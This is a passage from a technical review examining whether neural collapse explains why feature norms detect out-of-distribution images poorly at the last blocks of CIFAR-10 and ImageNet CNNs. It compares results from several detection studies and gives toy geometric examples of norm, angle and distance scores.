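Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, measured CDNV across the layers of a ResNet18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Features were most collapsed at the penultimate layer even for these images, so corrupted images of familiar objects still cluster by class there.

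But their curves probably do not separate the last two blocks. They number the layers 1 to 8 and list sizes of 8,192, 4,096, 2,048 and 512 for layers 5 to 8, but the last two blocks of a ResNet18 have outputs of equal size. Layer 8 is therefore more likely the pooled feature vector, and layer 7 the output of the last block.

### From collapse to a large norm

Collapse could explain a weak last block through four premises:

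1. The last block is more collapsed than the block before it.
2. In a collapsed block, each familiar image has features close to one of a few class points, and training has fixed how far those points lie from zero.
3. The block sends unfamiliar images towards the same points, so their features have the usual length as well.
4. The block before it is less collapsed, so its norm still depends on how much of an image the filters respond to.

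Yu and colleagues neither measure collapse nor make this argument, so it is an interpretation of their results.

The evidence that the last block is more collapsed is mixed. The plateau that Parker and colleagues found suggests that within-class spread could be about the same in the last two blocks. If so, the blocks would differ only in the angles between class means, which keep growing.

For training images, the fixed lengths follow from complete collapse, with the small complication that NC2 makes the class means equally long when measured from the overall mean, while a feature norm is measured from zero. *BootOOD* (2025) nevertheless describes consistent feature norms across classes as an important consequence of collapse. Consistent norms would help a norm detector, because one threshold could serve every class.

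The weakest premise is that unfamiliar images land near the same points as training images, since neural collapse describes only training images. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) argue the opposite, reasoning that familiar features must move away from zero to make room for evenly spread class means, while nothing in training pushes unfamiliar features outward. In their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the sum of the penultimate features separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but Yu and colleagues found that the norms overlapped heavily at the last block of their own CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Whether unfamiliar images inherit a large norm therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained, even for the same architecture and pair of datasets.

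The last premise also needs a qualification, because low collapse alone does not make a norm useful. The first block is the least collapsed, but its norm mostly reflects edges. Under the collapse account, the best block should therefore be deep enough to respond to objects but not so deep that its features for all objects look alike.

### The chosen blocks as a test

If the best block lies near the start of the tunnel, it should come earlier in CIFAR-10 networks than in ImageNet networks, which have a hundred times as many classes and probably shorter tunnels. The blocks Yu and colleagues chose roughly fit this pattern. All three CIFAR-10 networks do best one or two blocks before the end, while the ImageNet networks VGG16 and MobileNetV3 do best at the last block. ResNet50, also trained on ImageNet, does not fit, but its ratios are so close together that it is weak evidence either way.

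The fully connected layers after the last block of VGG16 and MobileNetV3 may matter too. If collapse is strongest just before the classifier, it would mainly affect those layers and leave the last block usable. This could explain why the last block works in VGG16 but not in VGG11, which the other explanations left open. But the extra layers would also shield the last block from the loss's pressure to lengthen features, so the difference could come from either effect.

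For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the depth of the chosen block can be compared with the depth at which the tunnel begins. In ResNet18, the tunnel begins at layer 13, which is the end of the sixth block if one counts convolutions, and the selection algorithm chose the seventh block. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, the tunnel begins at layer 7. If it also begins there in VGG11, the chosen sixth block is just before it. Both choices would then be within one block of the tunnel's start, but two random choices among eight blocks would both fall that close about one time in seven.

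Wang and colleagues' results with a different score count against the collapse account. In their VGG-16, layer 9 detected unfamiliar inputs poorly on CIFAR-10 even though it is not far into the tunnel. Going from 10 to 100 classes moved the best layer from the thirteenth to the third, but under the collapse account, adding classes should not move it earlier. Because the score was not the norm, these results do not refute the account, but the tunnel's start is clearly not the best layer for every score.

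The differences that complicate the comparison of VGG11 and VGG16, such as image size and training recipe, could also produce this pattern without collapse. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse after networks had learned to classify every training image correctly, but ImageNet networks typically stop training well short of that point. Yu and colleagues report test accuracy but not how well each network fits its training data.

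Batch normalization is the hardest confound to remove because it seems to affect collapse itself. Harun and colleagues trained one VGG17 with batch normalization and another with GroupNorm and weight standardization. NC1 in the main part of the network was 1.40 with batch normalization and 2.18 without it, so replacing batch normalization weakened collapse. If a network does better without batch normalization, the cause could therefore be either weaker collapse or another effect of removing batch normalization.

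The two accounts still make different predictions about some experiments:

| Experiment | If mismatched statistics spoil the last block | If collapse spoils the last block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recompute the normalization statistics on unfamiliar images | The norm gap returns | The gap stays small |
| Keep training after the network fits every training image | Little change | The gap shrinks further |
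| Train on more classes or partly random labels | No clear change | The best block moves towards the end |
| Replace batch normalization while holding NC1 constant | The gap returns | The gap stays small |

When Sun and colleagues ran the recomputation on an ImageNet ResNet-50, its outsized activations disappeared, which supports mismatched statistics as the cause in that network. VGG11 has no normalization layers, yet its norm gap shrinks in the last two blocks, which points to collapse, or at least some cause other than batch normalization. The two causes could operate in different networks.

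The most direct test would be to measure NC1 at every block of Yu and colleagues' six networks and compare it with the norm gap. Unlike NormRatio, this requires class labels, but no new training. The test should also measure how far unfamiliar images are from the class points, since the account depends on where those images fall.

### Evidence that collapse helps detection

Harun and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this account. They measured collapse and detection at various layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and found that more collapsed layers detected unfamiliar images better, with a correlation of 0.77 over four sets of unfamiliar images. Features from more collapsed layers transferred less well to new classes, with a correlation of −0.60. Harun and colleagues call this a trade-off and suggest using different layers for detection and transfer.

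Their method divides the network accordingly. A penalty in the main part, the encoder, keeps features from crowding together. On top sits a projector, two added layers whose frozen weights encourage the evenly spread class points of NC2. They then scored images with energy. The table gives NC1 and the average FPR95 on eight unfamiliar sets:

| Network | Features | NC1 | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
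| VGG17 | Ordinary training | 0.77 | 94.9% |
| VGG17 | New method, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | New method, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| VGG17 | New method, one-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| VGG17 | New method, wider projector | 0.32 | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary training | 2.47 | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | New method, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | New method, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% |

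Within each network trained by the new method, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder and detects better. Across networks, more collapse does not always mean better detection. The ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the new encoder but detects worse, and the widest projector has the lowest NC1 but not the lowest FPR95. The ViT-Tiny projector is less collapsed than the ordinary network but detects better.

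The correlation within one network might not be caused by collapse. Deeper layers are more collapsed, but they also respond to more meaningful patterns, and either property could improve detection. All the FPR95 values are high, perhaps partly because some of the unfamiliar sets are not unfamiliar enough. ImageNet-R, for example, contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

The result may not conflict with Yu and colleagues' findings. Both groups found that deep layers work well in a VGG network trained on ImageNet classes, and Harun and colleagues did not test feature norm or networks trained on CIFAR-10.

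Liu and Qin built a detector directly on the geometry of collapse. Its score for an image with feature vector h and predicted class c is

score = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α · ‖h‖₁

where w_c is the weight vector of the predicted class and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values. The first term is large if the features, measured from the overall mean, point along the weight vector, as NC1 and NC3 imply for training images. The second term rejects images with weak features, and α sets its influence. They choose α using images of random noise.

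The method does not need complete collapse. By epoch 50, familiar images in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 already aligned with the class weights better than SVHN images did, and the score reached an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN, against 91.3% for MSP. *MahaVar* (2026), whose detector also relies on collapse, notes that this geometry appears before training has fully converged.

Liu and Qin added the norm because the angle works less well in networks whose classes cluster weakly, such as a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also observe that scores that depend on feature length, such as energy, do comparatively well on ImageNet, while scores that depend on clustering, such as KNN, do better on CIFAR-10. This is some of the best support for the collapse account because it suggests that the last layer's norm is most useful where collapse is weakest, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

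### Why norms, angles and distances respond differently

Consider a layer with two features and three classes whose means lie at distance 10 from zero, 120° apart. An unfamiliar image can miss the class points in several ways:

| Image | Norm | Cosine with the nearest class mean | Distance to the nearest class mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar image at its class mean | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, halfway between two classes | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
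| Unfamiliar, weakly activated | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar, at a class mean | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Feature norm cannot separate the halfway image from a familiar one, but angle and distance can. Angle does not detect the weakly activated image. No score computed from these features can detect the image whose features match a class mean.

Suppose that before collapse, familiar images lie up to 8 units from their class mean and have norms between 2 and 18. A distance or norm detector that accepts all of them must also accept the weakly activated image, which lies 7 units from the mean. If collapse reduces the spread to 1 unit, the familiar norms lie between 9 and 11 and both detectors reject that image. Collapse of the familiar images therefore helps detection as long as the unfamiliar images stay where they are. It hurts if the same layers also pull unfamiliar images towards the class means. The norm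 then fails earlier than the other scores because an image can reach the usual norm without coming close to any class.

This distinction fits the last block of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, where the angles still help detection after the norm stops working. It also helps interpret a result from Uselis and Oh. They compared the average squared distance between test and training images with the average among training images, and defined a layer's sensitivity to a shift as how far the ratio of the two is from 1. In photographs of faces, intermediate layers were less sensitive than the penultimate layer for groups that were rare in training.

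Collapse can raise this measure even if the test images hardly move. Suppose the average squared distance is 4 among training images and 5 between test and training images, so the sensitivity is 0.25. If collapse lowers the first average to 0.5 and the second to 2, the sensitivity rises to 3. The final layer can therefore make a shift easier to detect by distance even in a network where it makes the norm less useful.

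Haas and colleagues found that normalizing the feature vectors during training made the last block's norm a much better detector. Harun and colleagues and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) both describe this normalization as a cause of early collapse. If they are right, a collapsed layer can still have a useful norm. The pressure to lengthen features, which normalization removes, would then be a better explanation than collapse for why the norm is a weak detector in ordinary networks.

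Researchers disagree, however, about what Haas and colleagues showed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites them as finding that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that normalization partly offsets this. The title of the version that Harun and colleagues cite, *Linking neural collapse and L2 normalization with improved out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks*, better fits the reading that neural collapse helps detection.

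*Don't Collapse Your Features* also tested a more forceful way of making classes compact, but it harmed detection. This was CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class centre. The paper's own detector instead normalizes the features and measures Mahalanobis distances at several depths. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) also combines several depths. It compares an image with the average features of each class at intermediate layers to capture differences between classes that appear before full collapse.

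### Training data from a single domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues describe a setting in which collapse is clearly harmful. Each of their training sets comes from one visual domain, such as satellite photographs, tissue samples or images of clothes. Every tissue image has been stained and magnified in much the same way, so the staining does not help to tell one class from another. The loss does little to make the network preserve such shared properties, although they would distinguish a tissue sample from a photograph of a car.

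A feature vector z can be split into a part z∥ along the directions that separate the classes and a part z⊥ at right angles to them. If z⊥ is small for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, the distance between any two images depends almost entirely on z∥. A distance detector will then miss an unfamiliar image whose z∥ resembles that of a familiar one. MSP and energy will miss it too, because z⊥ has little effect on a collapsed network's class scores.

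The effective rank measures how far the features have collapsed. It is 10 if the features vary equally in ten directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies in one. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, vary more within each class, and their effective rank stayed much higher.

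In 38 of 40 training runs with the ordinary loss, though, unfamiliar images still had a larger z⊥ on average than familiar ones. This difference works against a norm score, which treats a larger norm as a sign of familiarity. The squared norm is ‖z‖² + ‖z⊥‖², so a familiar image with ‖z‖ = 10 and ‖z⊥‖ = 1 has a norm of 10.05, and an unfamiliar one with ‖z‖ = 9.5 and ‖z⊥‖ = 3 has a norm of 9.96. The norms are almost equal even though either part alone would separate the images. Yang, Kar and colleagues did not test the norm, but this kind of cancellation could hide a difference at a collapsed last block.

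Their remedy is to take the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, remove the part that separates the classes, and train the network to predict the rest alongside its normal task. With a ResNet-50, this lowered the FPR95 of KNN on images from other domains by 12.9 points on average. DINOv2's features gave an FPR95 of 1.1% on such images but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain, so detecting both requires features that reflect both the domain and the classes.

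Their account applies less directly to Yu and colleagues' networks, because they regard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as covering many domains. For single-domain data, an earlier block might keep some of the colour and texture that the final features lose. Rai and colleagues found that early layers worked best for tissue images in one medical model, which is encouraging, although that model learned from image captions rather than class labels. The jigsaw method could easily miss such a block, for the same reason that it is poorly suited to networks trained on fabrics or stone.
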